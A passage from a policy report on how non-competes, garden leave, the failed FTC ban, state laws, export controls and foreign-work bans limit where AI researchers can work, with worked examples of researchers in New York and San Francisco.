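None of these studies measured the effect of non-competes on AI researchers as a group. The closest large dataset covers their careers but not non-competes. Education Research Report's *Universities Are Struggling to Keep AI Talent* (2026) describes a study that followed 42,000 AI researchers over two decades by linking their publications to census records. The top 1% of publishing scientists in industry now earn $1.5 million a year more than comparable academics, a gap that has grown fivefold since 2001. Researchers who move from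 universities to companies publish less and patent more, and increasingly go to large established firms.

The Michigan estimate gives a rough idea of how enforcement might affect AI researchers' mobility. Suppose 1,000 researchers work in a state that does not enforce non-competes, and 100 of them change employers each year. If the state began to enforce the clauses and the researchers responded like Michigan's inventors, the number changing employers would fall by 19.8%, to about 80. If they were also one standard deviation more specialised than the average inventor, it would fall by another 12.4%, to about 70.

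The other estimates give a wide range:

| Group | Effect | Moves remaining out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Technology workers in Hawaii | Ban raised departures by 11% | 90 |
| Inventors in Michigan | Enforcement cut moves by 19.8% | 80 |
| Inventors after a typical rise in enforceability | Moves fell by 31% after five years | 69 |
| Inventors at venture-backed companies | Moves fell by 64% after five years | 36 |
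| Freelance recruiters, after a reminder | Clause cut moves by 36% to 52% | 48 to 64 |

The Hawaii figure includes people who left for any reason, while the recruiters' figure covers only moves to one competitor. Anyone who needs a single number for AI researchers could start with 80, though it is not very reliable.

The true number would probably be lower. Most of the estimates are averages over everyone in a state, including people who never signed a non-compete and people whose employers would never sue. A frontier AI company has a strong reason to enforce its non-competes and the money to do so. Its researchers are also highly specialised, and nearly every employer that could make full use of their skills is a competitor.

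Other differences suggest instead that non-competes restrict AI researchers less than the workers studied. A rival that wants a researcher enough can pay the legal costs, pay the researcher through a year without work, or offer a job in California. Michigan's most cited inventors were the most likely to leave the state, and many leading AI companies are in California, where their employees don't need to move to escape a non-compete. A researcher who has already made several million dollars can also afford to wait until a non-compete expires, which an ordinary engineer could not.

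The results therefore apply best to someone like the researcher in New York, who has an enforceable clause and works in a narrow field, and least to a star researcher in San Francisco. For both, delay may matter more than whether the move eventually happens. In a study that follows inventors for 20 years, a move that comes nine months late counts almost the same as one that comes on time. In AI, nine months can be long enough for a researcher's knowledge of how to build the world's best model to become outdated.

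The number of moves is also a poor measure of how much knowledge spreads. If 100 researchers would have changed laboratories and 80 still do, the laboratories probably learn much more than 80% of what they would have learned, because once one person has explained a method to a new employer, the next person from the same team has less to add. This is less true of tacit skills, since a company may need several experienced people to reproduce them. But to contain frontier knowledge by making non-competes enforceable, a government would need to stop nearly all the relevant moves, and even under the largest estimate in this section, more than a third would still happen.

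## The federal non-compete rule and the state laws that followed, 2023 to 2026

In January 2023, the FTC proposed to ban nearly all non-competes in the United States. The ban would have given a researcher in New York much the same freedom to change jobs as one in San Francisco. The FTC received more than 26,000 comments, over 25,000 of them in favour, and adopted a final rule on 23 April 2024 by three votes to two. A federal court in Texas set the rule aside about two weeks before it was due to take effect on 4 September. The FTC has since stopped defending the rule, so whether a non-compete binds a researcher still depends mainly on the state.

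### What the rule would have done

The FTC's *Non-Compete Clause Final Rule* would have barred employers from signing new non-competes with any worker, enforcing existing ones against most workers, or telling those workers that they were subject to one. The last prohibition would have covered reminders like those that kept freelance recruiters away from a competitor in the experiment by Cowgill and colleagues. Employers would also have had to notify each worker whose existing non-compete could no longer be enforced. The FTC estimated that 30 million people, nearly one in five American workers, had a non-compete.

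Existing non-competes could have stayed in force only for senior executives, whom the FTC put at less than 0.75% of workers. A senior executive had to earn at least $151,164 a year and hold a policy-making position, with final authority over significant aspects of the business. Most researchers at leading AI companies would easily have met the pay test, but few held policy-making positions. Advising on policy or having authority over a single subsidiary did not count, so even the head of research at a laboratory owned by a larger company would probably not have qualified. The rule would therefore have released most of these researchers from existing non-competes, even those earning $10 million, but not the companies' finance chiefs.

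The rule had gaps that mattered for AI. It covered only clauses restricting work in the United States, so an employer could still have barred a researcher from joining a laboratory in London or Beijing. It also exempted non-competes that people agreed to when they sold a business or their stake in one, however small the stake. The rule would have overridden weaker state laws but left stricter ones, such as California's, in force.

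The FTC argued that employers had other ways to protect themselves, since more than 95% of workers with a non-compete had also signed a confidentiality agreement. The rule still allowed garden leave as long as the worker's total pay and benefits stayed the same, according to *FTC Issues Final Rule Barring Employee Non-Compete Agreements* (2024), a summary by the law firm Gibson Dunn. An AI company in New York could therefore have replaced a 12-month non-compete with 12 months' notice on full pay and benefits. For a researcher paid mostly in shares, that arguably meant letting the shares keep vesting. The rule's main effect might have been to make employers pay for the delay before researchers changed jobs, rather than to shorten it.

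The FTC forecast that the rule would lead to more than 8,500 extra new businesses and 17,000 to 29,000 more patents a year, and would raise the average worker's earnings by $524 a year. Its *Non-Compete Fact Sheet* put the total rise in earnings at $400 billion to $488 billion over ten years. These figures are uncertain because they rest on studies of changes in state law. When one state limits non-competes, some of the gain may come from people and companies moving in from other states, which could not happen under a national ban.

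### Whether the FTC had the power to make it

The lawsuits were mainly about whether the FTC had the power to ban non-competes, and much less about whether a ban was a good idea. Under section 5 of the FTC Act, the agency must prevent businesses from using unfair methods of competition. Under the same section, it holds a hearing and, if it finds a violation, orders the company to stop. Section 6(g) lets the agency "make rules and regulations for the purpose of carrying out" the act. The FTC read the two sections together as giving it the power to ban an unfair practice across the whole economy. Its opponents thought section 6(g) covered only procedural rules, such as how to run those hearings.

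The FTC's best precedent was *National Petroleum Refiners*, a 1973 case about a rule requiring octane ratings on petrol pumps. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that section 6(g) allowed rules that bind businesses, and the Seventh Circuit later agreed. In 1975, Congress set out a detailed procedure for rules about deceptive practices and added that this did not affect "any authority" the FTC had to make rules about unfair competition. The Senate had rejected a House proposal to forbid such rules. Congress knew about the 1973 decision and left it standing, which is probably the best argument for the FTC. But by writing "any authority", Congress avoided saying whether the FTC had this power, and it did not grant the power if the FTC lacked it.

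Opponents based their case partly on where section 6(g) appears in the statute. It is seventh in a list of 12 powers, almost all of them investigative, and it begins with a power to classify corporations. It provides no penalty for breaking a rule, though Congress usually included one when it wanted an agency's rules to bind the public. For most of its first 48 years, the FTC denied that it could issue binding rules. It began issuing them under section 6(g) in 1962, but issued none between 1978 and the non-compete rule.

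Three federal trial courts considered these arguments in the summer of 2024, and each reached a different result.

In July, Judge Kelley Hodge in Pennsylvania refused to suspend the rule for ATS, a tree-care company with 12 employees. ATS said it would have to cut back its training if staff could leave for competitors, but it had no evidence that any of them planned to leave. Hodge also thought the FTC would probably win, because an agency told to "prevent" unfair competition can act before it happens. According to the trade publication HR Dive, she found the ban was within the FTC's "core mandate".

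In August 2024, Judge Timothy Corrigan of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled in *Properties of the Villages, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission*. He suspended the FTC's non-compete ban only for the company that sued, an estate agency whose agents all had non-competes. Corrigan called the questions "important and close" and accepted that the FTC had at least some power to make binding rules about unfair competition. He based the suspension on the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress for a rule of extraordinary economic and political significance. Seyfarth Shaw's *More Bad News for the FTC* (2024) quotes his view that Congress "normally intends to make major policy decisions itself".

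The more money the FTC expected its non-compete ban to move from employers to workers, the harder it became to argue that Congress had authorised the ban in a brief clause about rules and regulations. An agency that tried to confine AI researchers to approved projects under a vague general power would have the same problem.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas ended the rule on 20 August 2024, in *Ryan LLC v. Federal Trade Commission*. Ryan, a tax-services company, had sued on the day the FTC adopted the rule, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and other business groups joined the case. The court held that section 6(g), which it described as a "housekeeping statute", gives the FTC no power to make binding rules about unfair competition, so it did not need the major questions doctrine.

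The Texas court also held that the rule was arbitrary and capricious, meaning that the agency had not reasonably explained it. The court found that studies comparing state policies could not justify the rule because no state had enacted so broad a ban. This is a fair criticism of the national forecasts, but it is too harsh on the studies, because California and several other states had refused to enforce nearly all employee non-competes for decades, and Michigan had such a ban until it accidentally repealed it in 1985.

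The court also faulted the FTC for dismissing narrower options, such as targeting only the most harmful clauses. The FTC had answered that case-by-case rules leave workers afraid of clauses no judge would enforce. The court thought the agency hadn't supported this claim with enough analysis. There is good evidence for the FTC's point, though, since non-competes deter people from changing jobs even in states where the clauses are void.

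Corrigan had protected only one company. Proskauer's *Florida Federal Court Enjoins Enforcement of FTC’s Non-Compete Rule* notes that the company had not asked for a nationwide order. The Texas court set the rule aside for every employer in the country, reasoning that the statute governing challenges to federal agencies tells courts to "set aside" unlawful rules and does not provide for relief limited to the parties.

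### Dropping the appeals

The FTC appealed the Texas and Florida decisions, but its leadership changed before either appeals court ruled. On 5 September 2025, the commissioners voted 3-1 to drop both appeals and accept the Texas judgment, according to the FTC. Rebecca Slaughter, who had voted for the rule in 2024, dissented.

Andrew Ferguson had voted against the rule and was now the agency's chairman. In *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), he called the rule's illegality "patently obvious" and complained that it would have cancelled 30 million private contracts and displaced laws in 46 states. He said non-competes themselves "can be pernicious", but he also objected that the previous leadership had spent thousands of staff hours on a rule that never helped a single worker. In four years, that leadership had brought only four cases against employers that used non-competes,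 and it settled three of them the day before proposing the rule.

The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit dismissed the Texas appeal, *Ryan, L.L.C. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2025), three days after the vote, so no appeals court has decided whether the FTC could ban non-competes. The two older appellate decisions in the FTC's favour still stand, but so does the Texas judgment, so the FTC cannot enforce the rule against anyone. The law firm Paul Weiss (2025) notes that in June 2025 the Supreme Court left undecided whether judges may set aside an agency's rule nationwide, so a future FTC could argue that the Texas judgment went too far. Issuing a new rule would be the more obvious route, but opponents could challenge that in Texas too.

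### One employer at a time

The FTC can still bring cases against particular companies under section 5. The day before the vote, it filed a complaint against Gateway, the country's largest pet cremation business, with almost 2,000 employees. From 2019, Gateway made nearly all new staff promise not to work in pet cremation anywhere in the United States for a year after leaving. When a competitor opened in one area, Gateway allegedly made all its employees there sign non-competes, including hourly workers who drove dead pets to the crematory. Gateway agreed to an order that stopped it from enforcing these clauses, and the FTC made the order final in November 2025.

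An order like this would do little for AI researchers. According to Gibson Dunn's *Trump FTC Abandons Non-Compete Clause Rule, Prioritizes Enforcement Actions* (2025), the proposed Gateway order made exceptions for some employees, including shareholders, very senior managers and people with unique access to confidential information. Many researchers at frontier AI companies own shares in their employer, and the researchers these companies most want to keep know things that few others do.

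The FTC's legal theory is also milder than the rule was, because it did not treat Gateway's clauses as automatically illegal. Paul Weiss' *FTC Enforcement Action Targets Broad-Based Non-Compete Agreements* concludes that the agency appears to have used the rule of reason, which would allow a non-compete that is the least restrictive way to achieve a legitimate aim.

Commissioner Mark Meador, who voted with the majority, listed factors he would consider in future cases, which suggest how an AI company might fare. He was more suspicious of clauses that last longer than one to two years, so a 12-month ban would be at little risk. He would consider workers' pay and skill, and AI researchers are highly paid and skilled. He would also ask whether a competitor could otherwise free-ride on the employer's investment, which AI companies fear will happen when someone who has seen their training runs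 leaves for a rival. Other factors could count against the company, including whether it has market power, whether its clauses reduce job changes, and whether a confidentiality agreement would be enough. A large AI company that used broad non-competes throughout its workforce could therefore still be vulnerable.

Later cases have mostly protected people in much less specialised jobs. Within days of dropping its appeals, the FTC sent warning letters to healthcare employers and staffing firms, according to JD Supra's *The FTC’s Recent Crackdown on Noncompete Agreements*. In December 2025 it acted against Adamas, a building services contractor whose contracts penalised certain employers in New Jersey and New York City for hiring its staff. Morrison Foerster's *FTC Steps Up Targeted Enforcement Against Employee Noncompetes* describes the workers as mainly low-paid cleaners, front-desk staff and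 security guards. Under the settlement, Adamas must tell them that they may work for the building's owner or for a competitor that wins the contract, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins.

On 15 April 2026, the FTC announced a case against Rollins, a pest-control company with more than 18,000 workers in the United States, according to Business Law Today's *The FTC’s Latest Actions Aimed at Worker Noncompetes*. The law firm Crowell & Moring reported that in June the FTC finalized an order ending a pest-control company's non-competes with tens of thousands of employees; the company was almost certainly Rollins.

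The Gateway and Rollins orders may have freed about 20,000 current employees between them, less than 0.1% of the 30 million the rule was meant to cover. Ferguson expects the orders to influence other employers. According to McDermott's *The FTC’s strategy on noncompetes in 2026*, he told an agency workshop in January that employers should study them carefully. He also said there that "many non-compete agreements likely violate our antitrust laws" (Troutman Pepper Locke, 2026). But Mondaq's *FTC Emphasizes Case-by-Case Approach in Workshop on Noncompete Agreements* found no sign that the agency planned another national rule.

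The FTC could start making more use of its standalone power against unfair competition under section 5 of the FTC Act, which it has rarely invoked. Law360's *FTC's Meador Wants To Reassert Standalone Authority* reports that Meador set out an ambitious plan to do so in September 2026. A section 5 case against one well-known technology company might influence AI employers more than several cases against pest-control companies, but the agency has not announced one over researchers' non-competes.

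### Bills in Congress

Congress could ban non-competes itself, which would avoid the objection that section 6(g) does not authorize the FTC to ban them. Members of both parties have introduced bills to limit non-competes.

Representatives Scott Peters, a Democrat, and Tom Kean, a Republican, reintroduced the Workforce Mobility Act on 1 September 2026. Peters' *Peters, Kean Reintroduce Legislation to Limit Noncompete Agreements, Boost Innovation and Productivity* (2026) describes the bill as limiting non-competes "except in certain cases". Such a general limit could help AI researchers unless an exception covered them.

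A newer bill, H.R. 10879, the Workers' Right to Compete Act, would almost certainly not cover researchers at leading AI companies. Ro Khanna, a Democrat whose district is in Silicon Valley, and Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, introduced it on 22 October. It would ban non-competes for employees earning less than $100,000 a year, as McGreevy (2026) reported in *GOP firebrand Luna joins California Democrat Khanna in surprising push*. Even junior researchers at those companies usually earn more than that. According to EconoTimes' *Khanna Introduces Bill to Restrict Noncompetes for Lower-Income Workers* (2026), the ban would extend to existing contracts 30 days after the bill became law, and the bill had gone to a House committee but had not had a hearing or a vote.

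The pay ceiling makes sense for the people the bill is meant to help. EconoTimes cites a study of Oregon, where hourly workers' average pay rose by 2% to 3% after the state stopped enforcing their non-competes in 2008. It is also easier to argue that a cleaner has no secrets worth protecting than to argue the same of an AI researcher, so bills that leave researchers out have better political prospects.

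### State law outside California

Since the federal rule failed, states have passed new limits on non-competes, but mostly for workers other than AI researchers. Law360's *States Curb Healthcare Noncompetes After FTC Ban Fails* describes a wave of new state laws protecting healthcare workers. Dozens of states restrict non-competes by profession or income, according to Gibson Dunn, but an income limit does not protect someone earning several hundred thousand dollars. As of September 2025, only California, Minnesota, North Dakota and Oklahoma banned nearly all non-competes.

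Washington, where Microsoft and Amazon have their headquarters, will join these states on 30 June 2027. Its new ban will void non-competes even if they were signed before that date. Until then, Washington allows them for employees who earn more than a set amount, as AI researchers generally do.

Texas is friendlier to employers. The Texas court in *Ryan* noted that the state's judges have enforced reasonable non-competes since at least 1899, and section 15.50 of the state's Business and Commerce Code sets out the conditions. The court cited *Marsh USA Inc. v. Cook* (2011), in which an executive had received stock options in return for agreeing not to solicit his employer's clients if he left. The Texas Supreme Court held that options could support such a promise. An AI company in Austin can therefore give a researcher shares in exchange for an enforceable restriction, as long as its length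 and scope are reasonable.

Florida has gone furthest in favoring employers. Its CHOICE Act of 2025 allows non-competes and garden leave of up to four years for many highly paid employees if the employer follows certain procedures. Under a four-year restriction, an AI researcher who left a job on 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT, could not have joined a competitor until 30 November 2026. By then, little of what the researcher knew about training models would still have been worth protecting, and much of the researcher's skill would have been out of date.

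New York's legislature voted in 2023 to join California in broadly banning non-competes, but Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed the bill, so judges continued to decide whether each agreement was reasonable.

### The researcher in New York

Suppose the pre-training researcher from the opening example resigns from a laboratory in New York. The employer imposes garden leave for the three months of notice, keeping the researcher at home on full pay. The 12-month non-compete begins when the job ends. The researcher can start at the rival 15 months after resigning if a judge enforces the whole non-compete, or after three months if the judge enforces none of it.

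The employer has a strong interest to protect, because the researcher knows which data the next model will use and which methods failed at scale, and at least some of that is probably a trade secret. The employer can also argue that the researcher's services are "unique or extraordinary", and could cite the rival's offer as evidence. A high offer alone does not prove this, because a company may offer a great deal for someone who is merely very good when such people are scarce.

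The researcher's best argument is that the non-compete lasts too long. If the next model comes out four months after the researcher stops work, competitors will soon be able to infer some of its methods, and three of those four months will have passed during garden leave. The employer would answer that knowing which experiments failed stays useful for longer, because a company does not publish its failures with the model. Hardship is a weaker argument for someone with several million dollars in savings, and weaker still if the employer offers to pay the researcher during the ban.

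A New York judge who finds the clause too broad can still enforce part of it. The state's highest court enforced part of the Buffalo accountant's agreement but refused to make him pay for clients he had not served at the firm or clients he had brought there himself. A judge could similarly enforce six of the 12 months, and the researcher would then start the new job about nine months after resigning. That seems the most likely result if the case reached a decision, though another judge could reasonably enforce the full year.

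The rival may prefer to avoid the argument by offering to keep the researcher away from pre-training for a few months, or by paying them to wait. Moving the job to San Francisco would be riskier, because the New York employer could sue at home first and ask for a nationwide order, as DraftKings did in Massachusetts.

New York courts are also more likely than California courts to uphold the researcher's promise not to recruit colleagues, because New York judges can consider whether it is reasonable instead of treating it as void. In both states, the confidentiality agreement applies and the researcher loses the unvested shares.

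## Laws that bar experts from working for foreign rivals, 2022 to 2026

Governments, as well as former employers, limit where some people may work. In 2022 the United States, South Korea and Taiwan adopted new limits meant to keep sensitive knowledge from foreign rivals, especially China. The American limits cover people who help China make advanced chips and people who have worked in intelligence. No American law yet restricts AI researchers in this way, though a senator proposed one in 2025.

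### Americans in China's chip industry

On 7 October 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced tight limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Export controls mostly apply to goods, software and technical information, but these also applied to people. According to the bureau's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), "U.S. persons" would need a licence to support the production of advanced chips at certain factories in China. That requirement took effect on 12 October, before the public had much chance to comment. The FTC, by comparison, adopted its non-compete ban 15 months after proposing it.

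A U.S. person is an American citizen, a permanent resident or a "protected individual" such as a refugee, as Learn Export Compliance's *Update on Restrictions on U.S. Persons Activities Under the Biden Administration* explains. American companies also count. The rule therefore covered an engineer who had left Shanghai to study in California, become an American citizen and gone home 20 years earlier, but not a Chinese citizen who had learned the same skills at an American company on a temporary work visa.

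The restriction is in section 744.6 of the export regulations (eCFR, *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”*, as of August 2026). Older parts of the section forbid Americans from supporting chemical or biological weapons anywhere, certain foreign nuclear and missile programmes, or military intelligence in China, Russia and several other countries. Support here includes any "contract, service, or employment" that the person knows may help.

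The chip provision is narrower. It applies to people who approve or deliver shipments to a Chinese company's advanced chip factory, or who install or repair the equipment, even when American export law would not otherwise cover the goods. It also covers some chipmaking equipment sent anywhere in China. It does not cover clerical work, published information or fundamental research. As worded, the provision would let an American keep a job in China's chip industry that involved none of the listed activities.

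The restriction has no end date. Officials presume they will refuse a licence for work with a Chinese-owned company, although they consider some applications case by case, for instance when an uncontrolled product would do the same job. The penalties for breaking the export rules are much heavier than those for breaking a non-compete. Under section 4819 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, anyone who wilfully breaks the rules faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. The government can also impose civil penalties, which in January 2025 were up to $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Penalties*.

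The legal basis is a little strained. The statute behind section 744.6 directs the President to control Americans' support for weapons such as nuclear explosives and missiles. The bureau brought chip factories under it by declaring that work on them "could involve" support for such weapons, though chips are used in household goods such as washing machines as well as in missiles. A government that wanted to use the same power over AI researchers would need a similar argument, which might be easier to make about a model that could help someone design a biological weapon.

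### What the chip rule did

Gordon (2022), in *Biden's chip controls may force Chinese-Americans working in China's semiconductor firms*, estimated that the rule could affect hundreds of Chinese-American executives. By 24 October, Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), a large Chinese maker of memory chips, had asked American staff in core technical jobs to leave, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Malay Mail's *China's YMTC asks core US employees to leave* (2022). Several had already left. TechSpot's *Chinese chipmaker YMTC is asking American employees to leave the company* quotes a complaint from someone in the Chinese industry: "You either give up your citizenship or quit your job." In November, RSIS (2022), a school of international studies in Singapore, reported that two American equipment suppliers, KLA and Lam Research, had suspended their dealings with YMTC.

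The number of people who left because of the rule is harder to establish. Simon Yang, an American passport holder, stepped down as YMTC's chief executive before the announcement. TechSpot reports a suspicion that he did so because of the restrictions, but the timing makes his case weak evidence.

The case of AMEC, a Shanghai company that makes chipmaking equipment, is better documented but more ambiguous. Zhang's *Tech war* reported that two American citizens resigned from its board some months after the rule. Both cited personal reasons, and a Chinese director, whom the rule could not have affected, resigned at the same time. One of the Americans, Du Zhiyou, stayed on as deputy general manager and a core technical employee. Two other Americans at AMEC gave up their status as "core technical personnel" but remained employees, according to Shen's *China's top chip equipment maker sees two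 US executives step aside*.

This is roughly what one would expect from a rule that restricts activities rather than employment, because people can keep their jobs by changing their duties. Compliance with such a rule is also hard to check. US officials can find out who sits on AMEC's board, but they can hardly know whether a former core engineer still gives informal advice.

Caixin's *From Silicon Valley to Shanghai* (2026) reported in January that AMEC's founder and chairman, Gerald Yin, has since given up his American citizenship and regained Chinese nationality. He is 82 and may have had reasons unconnected with export controls, but the rule does not apply to someone who is no longer a U.S. person. The rule therefore gives experts who want to stay in China's chip industry a reason to cut ties with the United States permanently, which is an odd result for a policy meant to keep American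 expertise from China.

No penalty against an individual under the chip provision appears to have become public, and nobody seems to have challenged the provision in court. The best-known recent penalties concern companies' exports. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *FY2025 BIS Annual Report* highlights a $95 million penalty against the software company Cadence for exports to blacklisted buyers. Yet the rule changed people's jobs almost at once. The freelance recruiters who stayed away from a competitor after a reminder responded similarly, though they faced only a contract claim.

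Some of this compliance probably went further than the rule required. Businesses complained that they would abandon deals when they could not tell whether a factory made advanced chips. In its 2023 revision (Federal Register, 2023), the bureau shared the concern but expected guidance to reduce overcompliance. It also warned that if foreign companies directed Americans to do restricted work, it could add the companies to the Entity List, which cuts an organisation off from many American goods. For a chip company that depends on American machines, being listed would be much worse than losing a few engineers. The wartime certificates of availability also put pressure on the hiring company, but the penalties were far weaker.

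The section makes a large exception for people who work for companies headquartered in the United States or a listed friendly country, provided that no Chinese company holds a majority stake. An American who services a machine in China for a Dutch company therefore needs no licence under the chip provision, but would need one to do the same work for a Chinese company. The government trusts the Dutch employer to obey its own country's export laws, so it doesn't need to monitor the engineer.

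### Former intelligence staff

The United States also restricts the later careers of its intelligence employees. A 2014 law only required them to report jobs with foreign governments, for up to two years after leaving, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Former Intelligence Employees Must Report Foreign Jobs*.

Congress went further after a scandal over Americans working for the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Former members of the American intelligence services and military had helped the UAE's government hack phones and computers, first through an American contractor and later through a company in the UAE. In September 2021, three of them agreed to pay about $1.7 million and accept limits on their future work to avoid prosecution for hacking offences and for providing defence services without a licence. Prosecutors could already use existing laws against what the three had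 done, but those laws did not forbid a former spy from taking the job.

In March 2022, Congress imposed a post-employment restriction, which limits later jobs by statute rather than by contract. Section 3073a of title 50 of the U.S. Code bars certain former intelligence staff from working for any foreign government for 30 months after they leave if the work relates to national security, intelligence, the military or internal security. The ban also covers advising a foreign government and working for companies that one controls or largely funds. In December 2022, Congress made the ban permanent for work on behalf of China, Russia, North Korea, Iran, Cuba and Syria.

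The ban depends on the job a person held, not on nationality. Each agency decides which of its positions give access to matters sensitive enough for the ban to apply, and it can include contractors and members of the armed forces assigned to the agency. The ban could cover an AI researcher at a private company if the company was a contractor for an intelligence agency and the agency designated the researcher's position. It probably covers few researchers at commercial laboratories now, but it would cover more if intelligence agencies brought them in to build or test models.

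A former employee can apply in writing for a waiver, which the head of the agency may grant only after finding that it will not harm national security. A waiver lasts up to five years and can be renewed, and the agency can revoke it on 60 days' notice. The 30-month ban is paused while a waiver is in force, so someone who left six months ago and then receives a two-year waiver still has 24 months of the ban left when the waiver ends.

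Former staff must also report relevant foreign jobs when they accept them and every year afterwards, and the section sets no end date for this duty. Anyone who knowingly and wilfully breaks the ban or fails to report can go to prison for up to five years. Agencies must send Congress quarterly notices of the waivers they grant. No prosecution under the 2022 ban seems to have been publicly reported.

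Congress gave some protection to people who were already in these jobs. Agencies must give staff written notice of the restrictions, and the December 2022 act required them to explain how staff could opt out of designated positions. The permanent ban applied only to people who still held such a position 45 days after their agency issued its new rules. In March 2023, the director of national intelligence released a directive on how to apply the section, ODNI's *Issuance of Intelligence Community Directive 712* (2023). An intelligence officer therefore accepts the restriction along with the job, much as Frank Snepp accepted the CIA's right to review his writing, but an American engineer in Shanghai had five days to respond to a restriction that nobody had mentioned when the job began.

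### The Hawley bill

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek alarmed American investors with a capable, cheap AI model. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, introduced a bill on 29 January to cut most ties between American and Chinese AI. *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China*, from his office, describes the bill as a ban on American companies doing AI research in China or with Chinese companies.

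The U.S. Senate bill, the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (2025), also covers individuals. It would bar citizens and permanent residents from intentionally doing AI research or development inside China, or anywhere else for or with a Chinese university, laboratory, company or government body. They also could not pass research information to any of these institutions. Unlike the chip rule, the bill has no exception for research meant for publication, so an American professor who wrote an AI paper with a colleague at a university in Beijing would break the law.

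Its definition of AI covers almost any software that uses computation to "make or aid decisions", so an American who helped a clinic in Shanghai build a spreadsheet for scheduling appointments could have broken it.

The ban has no time limit, and the bill provides no licence or waiver. An individual who broke it would face a fine of up to $1 million, lose any federal grants and contracts, and be ineligible for federal financial assistance for five years. The government could sue for three times its losses and ask a court for an injunction, which might stop a researcher from starting a job in China. Permanent residents would have the most to lose, because the bill adds the offence to a list of crimes that can lead to deportation. The research ban carries no prison term, but people could go to prison for breaking the bill's separate bans on investing in or lending to certain Chinese AI companies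 and on importing or exporting AI technology and intellectual property. The export ban includes trade secrets, so a researcher who took an old employer's secrets to a Chinese laboratory could face 20 years in prison, the same penalty as for breaking the chip rule.

Gupta and Reddie (2025), in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation*, warned that the bill could stifle American research and weaken the country's technical lead. The import ban alone makes this plausible, because it would have stopped American researchers from bringing in AI technology developed in China, presumably including models that Chinese companies let anyone download. Being unable to study that technology would make it harder for them to stay ahead of Chinese competitors.

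The bill was still in the Senate Judiciary Committee in July 2026, according to PolicySoup's overview, and will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027.

The US government has since kept its focus on hardware. An export rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips bound for data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies. It also rescinded a control on AI model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). None of the main changes the firm lists limits where AI researchers may work.

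Suppose the pre-training researcher in San Francisco is an American citizen and wants to join a Chinese AI developer. The chip provision does not cover training language models, and the ban on former intelligence staff applies only to people who have held a designated position. The researcher would need a licence if they knew the work might help Chinese military intelligence. Taking the old employer's secrets would be unlawful, and some unpublished technical information may need a separate export licence. Otherwise, these laws would not prevent the researcher from taking the job.

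### South Korea, Taiwan and China

South Korea relies partly on contracts. Under a law in force since August 2022, the government designates national strategic technologies, including advanced chips, displays and batteries. It can also designate specialists who work on them, and employers may sign contracts with these specialists that limit moves to foreign companies in the same industry for a set period. An employer that fears a leak can ask the government for a specialist's travel records. The law imposes prison terms for leaking the technology abroad, but a specialist who takes a forbidden job without leaking anything has only breached a contract. Korean courts consider whether non-competes are reasonable, so an employer might lose if the period were too long.

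This arrangement would suit AI companies better than researchers, since the state helps companies enforce a restriction they wrote themselves. A specialist who wants to work abroad has to ask an employer with strong commercial reasons to refuse, whereas a former American intelligence officer asks an agency that is supposed to consider only national security.

Under amendments passed in 2022, Taiwan requires people who work on core technologies with a certain level of government funding, or who left such work less than three years ago, to get official approval before visiting mainland China. The fine for going without approval is between NT$2 million and NT$10 million (very roughly $60,000 to $300,000). Under a separate law, stealing these technologies for a foreign power carries a prison sentence of five to 12 years.

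Taiwan also pursues recruiters, because travel permit rules do little to stop an engineer in Taiwan from working for a Chinese company's local office. Chinese companies need permission to operate in Taiwan, and in March 2025 investigators announced that they were looking into 11 of them, including China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, for illegally poaching engineers.

China's own controls on AI researchers are much less clear. In early 2025, news outlets citing unnamed sources reported that officials had advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs not to visit the United States, and that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. Chinese law lets the authorities stop citizens from leaving if their departure might endanger national security, so officials would not need a special rule for AI. The reports are reasonable evidence of pressure on some prominent people, but they do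 not show a general ban. Without a published rule, outsiders cannot tell how long a restriction lasts or how to get it lifted.

### Foreign employers and domestic ones

These laws and proposals restrict work for foreign employers, work in foreign countries, or travel. None confines experts to a list of approved employers at home. An engineer who leaves YMTC can join any American chipmaker, and an intelligence officer can join an American technology company the day after leaving the service. As far as anyone has reported, a Chinese researcher without a passport can still move between Chinese laboratories.

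The chip rule's exception for American and allied companies comes closest to a list of approved employers, but it covers every company in dozens of countries except those with a Chinese majority owner. A law that allowed frontier AI work only in approved projects might leave a researcher with three possible employers or only one. It would also need a different justification. It is much easier to explain why an American should not help a foreign military than why the same person should not help a law-abiding American company, and a government could not rely on these precedents without justifying the second restriction.

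They are more useful for deciding whom a law should cover. The chip rule applies based on citizenship and residence, which would work badly for AI because many researchers at American laboratories are foreigners on temporary visas. Section 3073a applies based on the jobs a person has held, so it could be adapted to cover everyone who had seen how a frontier model was trained, with advance notice and a chance to decline the post. Even then, American prosecutors could not reach a Chinese citizen who had worked in San Francisco and gone home to Beijing, and the threat of five years in prison would matter only if that person wanted to return to the United States.

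## Garden leave at Google DeepMind and the law outside the United States

English judges enforce garden leave and reasonable non-competes without needing a statute, and Google DeepMind reportedly uses both to keep departing researchers in London from joining rivals for months. In April 2025, Business Insider reported, citing four anonymous former employees, that DeepMind's British contracts barred some staff from working for a competitor for up to 12 months after they stopped work at Google. Six months was more common, and the longest restrictions applied to some senior researchers. Google reportedly kept paying people during these periods.

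Google replied that its contracts matched market standards and that it used non-competes selectively to protect its legitimate interests. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind research director, had moved to Microsoft, which was competing for the same researchers. He wrote on X that every week someone from DeepMind asked him in despair how to escape a notice period or a non-compete. He called the terms an abuse of power and told people not to sign them.

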